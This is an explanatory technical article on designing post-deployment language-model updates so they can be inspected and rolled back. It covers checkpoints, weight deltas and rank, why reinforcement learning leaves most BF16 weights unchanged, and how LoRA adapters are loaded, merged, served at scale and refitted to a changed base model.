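# Designing post-deployment model updates to be inspected and reversed

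## What changes when a deployed model is updated, and what undoing it means

A large language model predicts text by performing a long series of calculations on its input, using stored numbers called weights. A current model has billions of weights, arranged in rectangular tables called matrices, and nearly everything the model can do depends on their values. Training sets those values, and developers continue to change them after release to add recent knowledge, fix faults or alter the tone of the answers. Some researchers want models that keep learning for as long as they are in use.

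Eventually one of these updates turns out to be bad, and the operator wants to undo it. If the operator kept a checkpoint, a saved copy of all the model's weights at one moment, they can restore that earlier model exactly, but the model loses everything it learned afterward. The alternative is to store each update in its own identifiable part of the model, so that the operator can switch off the bad one and keep the rest.

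### Training, forgetting and the weight delta

OpenAI has described how it usually updates the models in ChatGPT. Engineers start from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on good responses written by people or other models, which makes such responses more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, some procedure scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one updated model and evaluates that model for launch. It released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the first year after the model's launch in May 2024.

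Training of this kind may change any weight in the model, and the result is called a dense update. Engineers can also freeze weights, which stops training from changing them. In an isolated update, they freeze the whole released model (the base model) and put everything new into added parts that the operator can switch off.

In a dense update, training a model on something new can weaken what it learned earlier, because the same weights support many abilities. Researchers call this loss forgetting. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says today's language models are largely static because of forgetting, and warns that a model that kept learning could accidentally lose its safety training. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) measured forgetting in a model that learned six sets of facts, one after another. After learning the five later sets, the model retained 19.3%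 of its recall of the first. When half of each new set's training material came from the earlier sets, it retained 84.8%. The experiment kept each weight within an allotted range, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary training.

Subtract the old weights from the new ones and what remains is the weight delta. For one small matrix it might look like this:

$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}7&5&6\\3&4&7\\4&6&12\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{new}}-\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}5&1&0\\2&2&4\\1&0&3\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{old}}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&4&6\\1&2&3\\3&6&9\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{delta}}
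$$

This delta has nine entries, but six numbers are enough to produce them. Every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), and multiplying the column (2, 1, 3) by that row gives the whole matrix. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of such column-times-row products that add up to it, so the rank here is 1. If the 9 were changed to a 10, the matrix would need two products and its rank would be 2.

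A large model might have a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. A delta of rank 8 for that matrix can be stored as eight columns and eight rows, which is only 65,536 numbers. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) store updates in this form. A delta stored this way can still change every entry of the matrix, as the rank-1 delta above does.

### Five weekly updates, one of them faulty

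Suppose an operator releases a model and updates it weekly for five weeks. After the fifth update, users notice that the model recommends an unsafe security setting, and the operator traces the fault to week two's training data.

If the updates were dense and the operator saved a checkpoint each week, the operator can fix the problem by loading the week-one checkpoint. This is an exact rollback, since every weight returns to its earlier value bit for bit. A checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which costs very little to store compared with the cost of training the model. But loading the week-one checkpoint also discards whatever the model learned in weeks three, four and five.

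Subtraction looks like a way round this. The final weights are the original ones plus five deltas,

$$\theta_5=\theta_0+\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\Delta_3+\Delta_4+\Delta_5,$$

and anyone who has the week-one and week-two checkpoints can compute $\Delta_2$ and take it away. The difficulty is that the training in weeks three to five started from weights that already included $\Delta_2$, and another starting point would have led to other deltas. What the subtraction leaves is a set of weights that no training run produced. It may work tolerably or badly, and only testing can tell.

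Isolated updates allow selective withdrawal, in which the operator detaches the part that holds week two and leaves the base model unchanged. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) demonstrates this on a small scale, giving each correction to a model's factual answers its own key in a routing table. Deleting one key restored the base model's original answer and left the other corrections in force. The test was illustrative and covered only single facts, which are among the easiest updates to keep separate. Even isolated updates can depend on earlier ones if the operator trained them with the earlier parts switched on.

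Most updates have both good and bad effects. *Beyond Learning* (2026) points out that a new version can score better overall yet do worse on tasks the previous version handled reliably, and argues for restoring only the abilities that were lost.

A third route keeps the later weeks of training without isolating anything. The operator returns to the week-one checkpoint and reruns the later training without the bad data. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) shows that such a replay can be exact. Its system logs a 32-byte record for every small batch of training data, together with the order of the examples, and omits the unwanted text during the replay. The replay was bit-exact on models of up to 2.8 billion weights, each on a single graphics processor in a tightly fixed software environment. Large models train on thousands of processors, where that degree of control is much harder to achieve.

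Replay also needs more than saved weights. According to *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), a checkpoint from which training can resume exactly must hold the internal state of the training algorithm and its schedule, the position in the sequence of data and the state of the random-number generator. *Unlearning at Scale* finds that replay avoids much of the computation when the removed data is localized and came late in training, while large removals scattered at random force a nearly complete rerun. In the example, the operator would have to repeat the training for weeks three to five, and for week two as well if part of its data was worth keeping.

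Some writing on the subject obscures all this by calling dense updates irreversible. Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, divides a model into a frozen core and a removable part, and defines an "unload" step that deletes the removable part. The paper scores recovery as

$$RF = 1-\frac{D(f_0,\,f_{\text{rec}})}{D(f_0,\,f_{\text{adapt}})},$$

where $f_0$ is the original model, $f_{\text{adapt}}$ the updated one and $f_{\text{rec}}$ the model after the attempted rollback. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities depart from another's. On two small models of the Qwen2.5 family, the removable part scored 1 and direct changes to the weights scored 0.

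The dense models scored zero because of how the experiment was set up. They had no saved copy of their original weights, so the reset restored nothing. That left $f_{\text{rec}}$ as far from the original as $f_{\text{adapt}}$, so the fraction came to 1 and the score to zero. With a checkpoint, the dense models would also score 1, as Konduru's own proposition about identical weights implies. The removable part can be unloaded cleanly only because the frozen core is an intact copy of the original. The experiment therefore compares keeping the original weights with discarding them, not dense updates with isolated ones.

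### Five properties that "reversible" runs together

People discussing updatable models tend to confuse five properties: exact rollback, selective withdrawal, isolation, attribution to data and interpretability. A design can have some of these without the others.

An update is isolated when its changes are confined to known parts of the model. An auditor can then list those parts, check that the base weights have not changed, and run the same questions with a part on and off. Isolation does not limit what a part does, however. An adapter with a few million parameters can affect the answer to any input.

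Exact rollback lets an operator end an incident quickly by returning to a model with a known record. It requires only a saved copy, so a wholly dense design can have it. But it restores only the weights, and other parts of a deployed service also affect its behavior. *Silent Updates* (2026) observes that changes to routing rules, retrieval settings and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) can all alter what users see while the model's public name stays the same. The study covered nine model providers and seven hosting companies, and found no provider that lets outsiders verify the link between the model on offer and the one in the published evaluations. *Context Scaling* (2026) recommends that rollback of the weights and rollback of outside state, such as stored memories, remain separately auditable. Otherwise an operator could restore earlier weights, leave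 a faulty memory file in place, and report that the incident was resolved.

Selective withdrawal removes a bad update and keeps the good ones. It requires either having kept that update isolated from the others or replaying the later training without it. It removes only the update itself, which may already have had effects elsewhere. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore calls for any rollback to also trace the update's descendants and copies.

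Attribution to data means tracing a behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. With it, an auditor could establish which supplier's documents the model learned the unsafe setting from, and the operator could correct them at the source. Weekly isolated parts allow a rough form of attribution, since any behaviour that disappears when week two's part is switched off presumably depended on week two's data. Weekly checkpoints of a dense model allow much the same. If the fault is absent from the week-one checkpoint and present in the week-two checkpoint, the operator knows to look in week two's data. Neither method identifies which examples, among perhaps a million, caused the fault.

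Interpretability is the hardest of the five to get. It means knowing what the update taught the model, ideally before release, when an overseer could still refuse it. Isolation leaves fewer numbers to examine, but nobody can detect a habit of flattery by reading 65,536 numbers any more than by reading 16.8 million.

### The case for dense updates

A dense update produces one model, which the operator tests. With isolated updates, five parts that can each be on or off make 32 different models, and every further part doubles the number. An operator who has tested only the version with all five parts on, and then detaches the week-two part, deploys a combination that nobody has evaluated. The week-one checkpoint, by contrast, has already been tested and used for a week, which matters a lot during an incident.

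Dense training can also change any of the model's weights, so it can revise existing abilities in place, whereas an isolated update has to fit into a part whose size and position someone chose beforehand. Returning to the last checkpoint is also simple, because nobody has to maintain a register of parts or work out which of them were trained together.

The value of being able to withdraw one update and keep the later ones depends on how long faults stay hidden. If monitoring catches a bad update within a day, going back to the previous checkpoint loses a day's learning, and the argument for isolating updates is weak. If the fault surfaces after six months of weekly updates, going back to the checkpoint from before the bad update also discards about 25 later updates, most of them presumably sound.

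### How one taxonomy sorts updates by rollback

The word "fine-tuning" covers dense and isolated updates alike, which makes it a poor guide for anyone who has to plan a rollback. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, classify 48 techniques by what changes in the system (mechanism), the goal, the data required, how long the change lasts (persistence), how much of the structure it affects (scope) and the type of model. The scope dimension is the one that bears on undoing. Its main categories are these:

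| Scope | Examples | What a rollback takes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | Full fine-tuning, retraining | Restoring a full checkpoint |
| Fused composition | Merging several models into one | Restoring a full checkpoint; the contributions of the parent models are no longer separable |
| Partial | Training only some layers, editing facts in the weights | Swapping back a separate output layer, or restoring a checkpoint where the change lies inside the model |
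| Modular | Swappable adapters, added experts | Removing or replacing the module |
| Input, output or activations | Prompts, retrieved documents, steering of internal signals | No weights to restore |

The table treats an update's size and its removability as separate matters. Editing one fact in the weights is a tiny change, but it counts as partial because it alters the base model. The table rightly lists LoRA as both partial and modular, since an operator who keeps the adapter as a separate file can remove it, while one who merges it into the base weights needs a saved copy to restore the original model. Continual learning, in which a model keeps updating indefinitely, also counts as partial, so an operator cannot rely on the classification alone to know that an update can be removed cleanly.

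Afdideh and colleagues use an invented change-log entry for a medical system to show what the vocabulary is for. In the original entry, engineers "fine-tuned" the model on recent hospital data to improve performance and incorporate new clinical guidelines. An auditor cannot tell whether the base weights changed. They rewrite the entry to list two changes, an adapter over a frozen base model and a revised collection of guidelines that the system searches when it answers. The operator can now roll back either change without the other.

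Afdideh and colleagues report no experiment to support their taxonomy's claim that only the adapter needs retesting after an adapter update, on the grounds that the base model's validation record still stands. There is good reason to doubt this claim. The base weights are unchanged, but the adapter's output feeds into the later layers of the network, so the combined model may answer differently even on questions unrelated to the update. Elsewhere they also caution that the taxonomy does not replace end-to-end validation. An operator who attaches an adapter should expect to repeat the tests that the base model passed.

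## What ordinary training does to the weights

Dense training can change any weight in a model but does not necessarily change all of them. If an ordinary update changed only one small region, an operator could treat that region as a removable part and would have little need for adapters. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have compared models before and after training and found that reinforcement learning often leaves most of the stored weights exactly as they were. But the weights it does change lie in nearly every matrix.

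### Count, rank and concentration

A delta can be small in three senses. It may be sparse, meaning it changes few weights. It may have low rank, meaning it is the sum of a few column-times-row products. Or it may be concentrated, meaning most of its size is in a few directions while many others contribute a little.

The three-by-three delta in the previous section shows how rank and concentration differ. Changing its 9 to a 10 raised its rank from 1 to 2. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits any matrix into column-times-row products that point in directions at right angles to one another, and ranks them by size. If size means the sum of the squared entries, the altered delta has a size of 215, and its two products have sizes $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$:

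$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}=\frac{214.88}{215}\approx 0.9995$$

All nine weights changed and the rank is 2, yet one direction holds more than 99.9% of the change.

A sparse delta can have a high rank. Suppose training changes every diagonal entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and nothing else. Only about 0.02% of the entries change, but the delta has rank 4,096, the highest possible, because no row is a linear combination of the others.

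### What training changed in released models

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after RL across seven training methods. RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, kept 86% of its weights unchanged even after more than 8,000 steps of RL. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

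The changes were spread across the layers, and almost every matrix received a similar share. The exception was the layer-normalization weights, which rescale the signals inside the network and hardly moved. In four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues report rank, the average rank of the deltas was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. An operator could not convert such a delta into a low-rank adapter without losing some of it.

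They then tested whether training only the weights that had changed would work as well as training all of them. After a full training run, they listed the changed weights, went back to the starting model, and repeated the training with the same data and settings while freezing every weight not on the list. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps. The retrained models scored slightly higher than the fully trained ones, averaging 41.9 against 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME.

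The retrained weights also matched those from the full run closely, at 94.0% of positions for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Much of that agreement is automatic, because weights not on the list kept their starting values in both runs. The test scores are better evidence that training did not need to change the frozen weights. Even so, operators could not use this method to confine an update in advance, since they would need to complete the full run to learn which weights to leave free.

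### How rounding hides small changes

Much of this sparsity comes from how computers store numbers. Most large models run in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits for each weight. BF16 has only 128 values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the number.

Take a weight of about 0.02. It lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where the gap between BF16 values is

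$$\frac{1/64}{128}=\frac{1}{8192}\approx 0.00012.$$

Near 0.02, the consecutive values BF16 can store are about 0.01990, 0.02002 and 0.02014. If a training step adds 0.000001 to a weight stored as 0.02002, the result is far closer to 0.02002 than to 0.02014, so it rounds back to 0.02002 and the weight doesn't change.

The step may still take effect later, because training systems commonly keep a second copy of the weights in FP32, a 32-bit format with much smaller gaps between values. The training algorithm updates the FP32 copy, and the system rounds it to BF16 each time the model runs. In the example, a little over 60 steps of 0.000001 in the same direction would move the FP32 weight past the halfway point to the next BF16 value, and the rounded weight would then change to that value.

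*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many weights changed in the BF16 and FP32 copies of a 30-billion-weight model during RL. RL systems often train the model on one group of processors and generate its responses on another, so they must regularly send the new weights from the first group to the second. Between one transfer and the next, about 0.6% of the BF16 weights changed, or 0.7% when the model was learning to act as an agent. In the FP32 copy from the same training, more than 99% changed, so the difference was due to the format alone.

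Results in other formats fit the same explanation. In FP16, which also uses 16 bits but has smaller gaps between values than BF16 for most weights, 2.4% of the weights changed. Only 0.07% changed in FP8, a coarser 8-bit format.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain why so few steps are large enough to register. They found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient, the signal the training algorithm uses to choose which way to move a weight. But the usual algorithm, Adam, typically moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate, a step-size setting that was 0.000003 in their experiments. To register immediately in BF16, a step generally has to be at least about 1/256 of the weight's size. At that learning rate, steps are normally large enough only for weights smaller than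 about 0.0008, and most weights in a language model are larger than 0.01.

### One step compared with a whole run

A figure for how much the weights change in one training step doesn't show how much they change over a whole run. Changes too small to survive rounding in one step can add up over many steps, and different weights may cross a rounding boundary at different steps. Published figures therefore look contradictory unless it is clear what interval each one covers.

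The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the tolerance used. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring BF16 values are closer together than that, so the test missed some real changes. In their appendix, a much tighter tolerance lowered the share of unchanged weights from 96.0% to 71.8% in one model and from 80.8% to 52.5% in another.

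Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one, counting a weight as unchanged only if

$$|\hat w-w|\le 0.001\times\max(|w|,|\hat w|),$$

where $w$ is the old value and $\hat w$ the new one. Any two different BF16 values of normal size differ by more than this, so the test is equivalent to checking that every bit is the same. They examined a different and mostly newer set of models, and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

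| Interval | Training | Format | Share of weights changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | RL | BF16, fixed tolerance | 4% to 31.5% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Whole run | RL | BF16, exact | 8% to 64% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Whole run | Supervised fine-tuning | BF16, exact | 81% to 99% | Zhu and colleagues |
| One training step | RL | BF16, exact | About 1% | Miahi and Belilovsky |
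| One synchronization | RL | BF16, exact | 0.6% to 0.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| One synchronization | RL | FP32 | More than 99% | Hu and colleagues |

RL still changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning under the stricter count, but some RL updates are not very sparse. Long and varied RL training left only 38% of one small model's weights unchanged.

Training steps often change the same weights again, so a few hundred steps do not change all of them, as they would if each step changed a different 0.6%. By the tenth synchronization that Hu and colleagues tracked, roughly three-quarters of the changed weights had already changed at an earlier one.

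### Why reinforcement learning changes fewer weights

Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that RL updates are sparse mainly because RL trains the model on text close to what it would already write. They reason that if the model already gives a response a high probability, learning from it should require little change to the weights.

Some good evidence suggests that training changes fewer weights when the data resembles what the model already produces, even without RL. When a mathematics model went through supervised fine-tuning on correct answers it had generated itself, 91.2% of its weights stayed the same. When models went through DPO on unfamiliar responses, only about 7% did. Removing a common penalty for drifting from the starting model made almost no difference, with 68.8% of weights unchanged instead of 69.8%.

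Rounding alone cannot explain these contrasts, since the models all used BF16, but the conjecture is also incomplete. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in FP32 and obtained models that performed identically but had no sparsity. When Zhu and colleagues made the steps larger by raising the learning rate in BF16 training, most of the sparsity disappeared. The nonzero gradients that Miahi and Belilovsky measured are further evidence, since they show that training was pushing on nearly all the weights that appeared unchanged.

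The two explanations are compatible. Training on familiar text may keep the total change to the weights small, and BF16 then hides changes too small to register. But the learning rate complicates the comparison. Miahi and Belilovsky found that RL became unstable at rates above about 0.000005, and they note that developers usually choose lower rates for RL than for supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues relied partly on public checkpoints whose full training settings were not always available, so some of the difference they attribute to familiar data may come from smaller steps. A clean test would vary the data while holding the learning rate and number format fixed.

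### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues combine several of these ideas in their three-gate theory of RL on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. Each gate is a condition that limits or filters the changes to the weights.

The KL gate limits how far one training step can move the model's behaviour. RL samples responses from the current model and makes the better ones more likely, so the new output probabilities stay close to the old ones. Zhu and colleagues show that a limit on the change in behaviour implies a limit on the change in weights. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new models is at most a small number $K$, then approximately

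$$\lVert\Delta\rVert_2\le\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}},$$

where $\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$ is the overall length of the weight change and $\mu$ is a lower bound on how sensitive the model's outputs are to changes in the directions that training uses. The result covers one small step, and it limits the size of the change without limiting how many weights share it.

The geometry gate affects where the change goes. A few strong directions account for much of what a trained matrix does. According to the theory, RL tends to avoid these principal directions, where a small change would disturb the outputs a lot, while supervised fine-tuning tends to follow them. The precision gate is the rounding described above, which hides the smallest changes and makes the rest look sparse.

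The best evidence for a stable pattern comes from five RL runs that started from the same small model but used different data and training methods. For each pair of runs, Zhu and colleagues divided the number of weights that both had changed by the number that at least one had changed. In one layer, this ratio averaged 0.55 to 0.60 depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The starting model evidently strongly influences which weights change.

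To test whether geometry was responsible, they rotated some of the matrices, which changed the individual weights but not the model's outputs. The overlap with an ordinary run then fell to chance in the altered layers and stayed high elsewhere. They regard this as strong causal evidence for the geometry gate, but it is weaker than that because a rotation also changes which weights are large and which are small. Rounding hides changes in large weights more readily, so the pattern of visible changes would probably have shifted even if geometry had no effect.

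Zhu and colleagues also compared the strongest directions of whole matrices before and after training. RL left them almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them considerably more. Because this comparison used whole matrices, it does not show whether the delta itself is concentrated.

The findings on rank leave that question open too. Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank deltas with every training method they checked, but rank counts large and tiny directions equally. Rounding alone can also raise the rank. If an operator added a rank-1 delta to a large matrix and rounded the result to BF16, the rounding errors would follow no simple pattern, and the stored difference would probably have a far higher rank. A nearly full-rank delta might still be concentrated in a few directions, which would be consistent with reports that RL can work through very small adapters.

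### A cheap record of what changed

Sparsity helps oversight by making it practical for an operator to keep a complete record of each small update. The record lists the position and new value of every BF16 weight that changed. Hu and colleagues rebuilt the updated model from such records during a training run and found that it matched the trainer's copy bit for bit at every synchronization.

In the uncompressed form, each changed weight takes four bytes for its position and two for its value. For a model with 70 billion weights, a synchronization that changes 0.6% of them needs about 2.5 gigabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for a full checkpoint. Miahi and Belilovsky sent compressed updates over the public internet for models with 7 billion weights. The updates averaged 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a full copy of the model.

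The saving shrinks as the interval grows. A full copy needs only two bytes per weight because it does not list positions, so the uncompressed record is smaller only while fewer than a third of the weights have changed. For the whole RL runs that Zhu and colleagues examined, the record would range from about a quarter to nearly twice the size of a full checkpoint. An operator who only wants to return to the version before a long run might as well keep the checkpoint.

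Reversing an update also requires the old values. The systems built by Hu and colleagues and by Miahi and Belilovsky send only the new ones, because they are meant to bring another copy of the model up to date. An operator could add the old values to the record, using two more bytes for each, or rebuild the earlier version from an older checkpoint and the records that followed it. Saving the values is safer than saving the differences between them, because repeated addition and subtraction in a rounded format can introduce small errors.

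Such a record restores the BF16 model that users interact with, but not the FP32 copy, in which nearly every weight has changed. If an operator restores the BF16 weights after a bad update but resumes training from the current FP32 copy, the system will round that copy to BF16 for the next step and bring back the whole update. To continue training safely, the operator must restore both the FP32 copy and the training algorithm's internal state from the same earlier point.

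### Why a sparse delta is not isolated

In the example of five weekly updates, subtracting week two's changes is a problem because the later updates were trained on top of them. A list of the weights that changed in week two does not solve this problem. If a later update changed the same weight again, restoring its value from before week two would also erase the later change.

Separate updates often change the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on two different datasets. Of the weights that changed in the sparser run, 67.1% also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7% expected by chance. They suggest that reusing part of the same set of weights could make training more efficient, but this overlap is a drawback for an operator who wants to withdraw updates separately.

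The overlap also limits what an auditor can learn from a map of the changed positions. If the starting model largely determines where changes appear, two updates that teach very different things may produce similar maps. An auditor needs other methods to work out what a delta means.

The size of a delta does not reliably indicate how much an update damaged older abilities either. Shenfeld and colleagues trained small image classifiers on a new task and measured how much of an earlier task they forgot. Three measures of the size of the weight change accounted for 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the change in the model's output probabilities on the new task, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, accounted for 96%. In their larger language models, the same measure of output change accounted for 71%. An overseer checking for such damage would therefore do better to test the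 model's outputs than to measure its weights.

Changes can spread widely even in a model that already has separate parts. Many large models divide some of their layers into experts, blocks of weights that each process only the inputs sent to them. Hu and colleagues tracked every expert tensor (an array of weights inside an expert) through ten consecutive synchronizations of the 30-billion-weight model. They found that 97.98% of these tensors changed at every synchronization, and only 14 out of more than 3,000 never changed. A tensor counts as changed if even one of its entries differs, so the figures measure how widely the changes spread, not how large they were. Still, the operator could not undo the update by removing one expert or a small group of experts.

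## Low-rank adapters as removable weight changes

Ordinary training changes weights in nearly every matrix, so an operator who wants a removable update has to decide before training which parameters the update can change. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a widely used way to set this limit, and engineers can store them in files separate from the frozen base model.

### Two small matrices beside a frozen one

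Inside a language model, a matrix $W$ turns a list of numbers $x$ into a new list, $Wx$. LoRA adds a second calculation to the first:

$$h=Wx+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and engineers choose a rank $r$ of 16. $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and reduces $x$ to 16 numbers. $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and expands those 16 numbers to 4,096. The model multiplies the result by $\alpha/r$ and adds it to $Wx$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition, and dividing by $r$ reduces the need to retune the training settings when engineers try a different rank.

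Although $BA$ can change every weight in $W$, training sets only the entries of $A$ and $B$:

$$\frac{16\times 4096+4096\times 16}{4096\times 4096}=\frac{131{,}072}{16{,}777{,}216}\approx 0.78\%$$

$A$ starts with random numbers and $B$ with zeros. Their product is therefore zero, so the adapted model initially matches the base model exactly. If both matrices started at zero, neither would change during training, because the gradient for each has the other as a factor.

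Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *LoRA* and tried it on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. The training algorithm kept internal state only for the adapter, which cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With rank 4 and two adapted matrices per attention layer, the saved adapter took up 35 megabytes, while a full checkpoint took up 350 gigabytes. Storing one base model and 100 such adapters would take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 complete models.

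The saved file contains $A$ and $B$ for each adapted matrix. To use it, an operator also needs the value of $\alpha$, a list of the adapted matrices, and the right base model. An auditor comparing two adapters should multiply out $BA$ first, because doubling every entry of $B$ and halving every entry of $A$ produces a different file but the same model.

Hu, Shen and colleagues chose a low rank because they expected that adapting a model to a new task would require only a low-rank change. Mukherjee and colleagues found nearly full-rank deltas after reinforcement learning, but this does not necessarily contradict that expectation. LoRA training produces a different delta, of rank 16 or less, rather than compressing one that dense training has already produced, and the resulting model is sometimes less capable.

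### Loading, replacing and switching off

Suppose the operator from the earlier example trains week one's update as an adapter, gives the file a version number, and loads it beside the base model. The documentation page *LoRA Adapters* describes how this works in vLLM, a program for running language models on servers. Each request names either the base model or an adapter, as if they were separate models. To switch an adapter off, the operator unloads it or directs requests back to the base model's name. Neither step changes the base weights.

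vLLM can also replace an adapter with new weights while keeping its name. This suits reinforcement learning, where the weights change continually, but in a public service it would mean that the same name gave different answers before and after the swap. An example in NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, a guide to the company's Dynamo serving software, loads a file marked "v1" under a name with no version number. An operator investigating an incident would need a log of which file was behind the name at each moment, preferably with a fingerprint computed from the file's contents.

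The fastest way to withdraw an adapter is to unload it from a running server, but allowing this creates a security risk. The vLLM documentation warns against loading adapters at runtime in production unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted, since anyone who can reach those controls could add an adapter as well as remove one. An operator who leaves runtime loading off can still direct requests to the base model or restart the server with a different list of adapters.

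vLLM allows only one adapter per prompt, which is awkward for an operator with five weekly adapters who wants all of them active. The operator can get round this by stacking the matrices. For two adapters, with the scaling factors already multiplied into the $B$ matrices,

$$B_1A_1+B_2A_2=\begin{pmatrix}B_1&B_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}A_1\\A_2\end{pmatrix}$$

Concatenating five weekly adapters of rank 16 produces one adapter of rank 80 that makes the same total weight change. To withdraw the week-two update, the operator rebuilds the combined file from the other four adapters.

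The operator might instead keep training a single adapter every week. They could still recover the base model, but the weekly changes would mix inside the adapter, as they do in a dense update.

### Why subtracting a merged adapter may not restore the base

Merging means computing $W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ once and storing the result in place of $W$, so the adapter adds no computation when the model runs. Hu, Shen and colleagues present this as an advantage over earlier adapters, which inserted extra layers that the model had to run one after another. On a single short request to a version of GPT-2, those layers increased processing time by 20% to 30%.

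An unmerged adapter can be rolled back exactly because the original $W$ is stored unchanged. When the operator switches the adapter off, the server stops adding the adapter's term and computes $Wx$ as before.

Once the adapter is merged, $W$ is gone unless someone kept a copy. Hu, Shen and colleagues propose recovering it by subtracting $BA$, which would work perfectly if computers stored weights exactly. In BF16, the 16-bit format described in the previous section, the gaps between storable values double at each power of two, so a weight that grows a lot during merging loses some of its precision. Take a weight stored as 0.000999, to which the adapter adds 0.0035:

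| Step | Exact result | Nearest BF16 value |
|---|---|---|
| Merge: add 0.0035 | 0.004499 | 0.004486 |
| Undo: subtract 0.0035 | 0.000986 | 0.000984 |

The restored weight is about 1.5% too small. Most weights would be restored more accurately. If merging leaves a weight between the same two powers of two, the rounding error is at most half the gap between adjacent representable values, and the final rounding almost always removes it. The weights at risk of a lasting error are mainly those close to zero, which a modest addition can make several times larger.

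A few slightly wrong weights might not noticeably affect the model's answers, but they would prevent an auditor from confirming the rollback by comparing file fingerprints, which change if even one bit changes. Errors could also build up on a server that repeatedly subtracts one adapter and adds another. Keeping the original base file avoids both problems.

### One server, thousands of adapters

Keeping adapters unmerged also lets many versions share one copy of the base model. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) is a server that does this on a large scale. When requests for different adapters arrive together, it calculates $Wx$ for all of them in one batch, then calculates the much smaller adapter term for each request and adds it.

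The server keeps the adapters in main memory and copies only those needed for the current batch to the graphics processor. It also checks the request queue so it can fetch the next adapters early. On the graphics processor, adapters share a pool of memory with the stored calculations for each conversation. The pool consists of small pages of equal size, so the server can load and remove adapters of different ranks without leaving unusable gaps.

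Sheng and colleagues served a 7-billion-weight model with rank-8 adapters on one GPU, which handled 8.05 requests per second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Speed hardly fell because the number of adapters in use at any moment stayed about the same. For comparison, they ran a separately merged model for each adapter on an older version of vLLM, which handled 2.04 requests per second with five adapters and ran out of memory at 100. Later systems have been designed to reduce the remaining delays. CaraServe, for example, starts processing a request on the CPU while the adapter is still loading, according to the review *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025).

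An operator can therefore compare updates by running last week's adapter and this week's side by side on the same machine and giving them the same questions, without a second copy of the base model.

There is less reason to keep an adapter unmerged when every user gets the same update. In a separate test, Sheng and colleagues found that merging was faster with a single adapter but slower once the server had to switch among several. An operator who sends one weekly update to everyone therefore has a reason to merge it, but should keep the base file and the adapter.

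### When the base model changes

An adapter is a change relative to a particular base model. If a developer updates the base from $W$ to $W+\Delta$ without changing the matrix dimensions, the server can still add the old adapter $BA$ without an error, giving $W+\Delta+BA$. But the engineers trained $BA$ to work with $W$, so they can't assume it works with the new base.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReLoRA* by training an 8-billion-weight Llama model further on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order. After each stage, they attached an adapter made for the original model and tested the combination on multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The adapter always did worse than it had on the original model, but still better than no adapter. Of the four stages, it did best after the last, so the number of updates alone does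 not indicate how badly an old adapter will fit.

Their method, also called ReLoRA, refits an old adapter in two steps. The first builds a starting point from the old adapter and a low-rank version of the change in the base:

$$\text{starting adapter}=u\,\Pi_r(\Delta)+v\,BA$$

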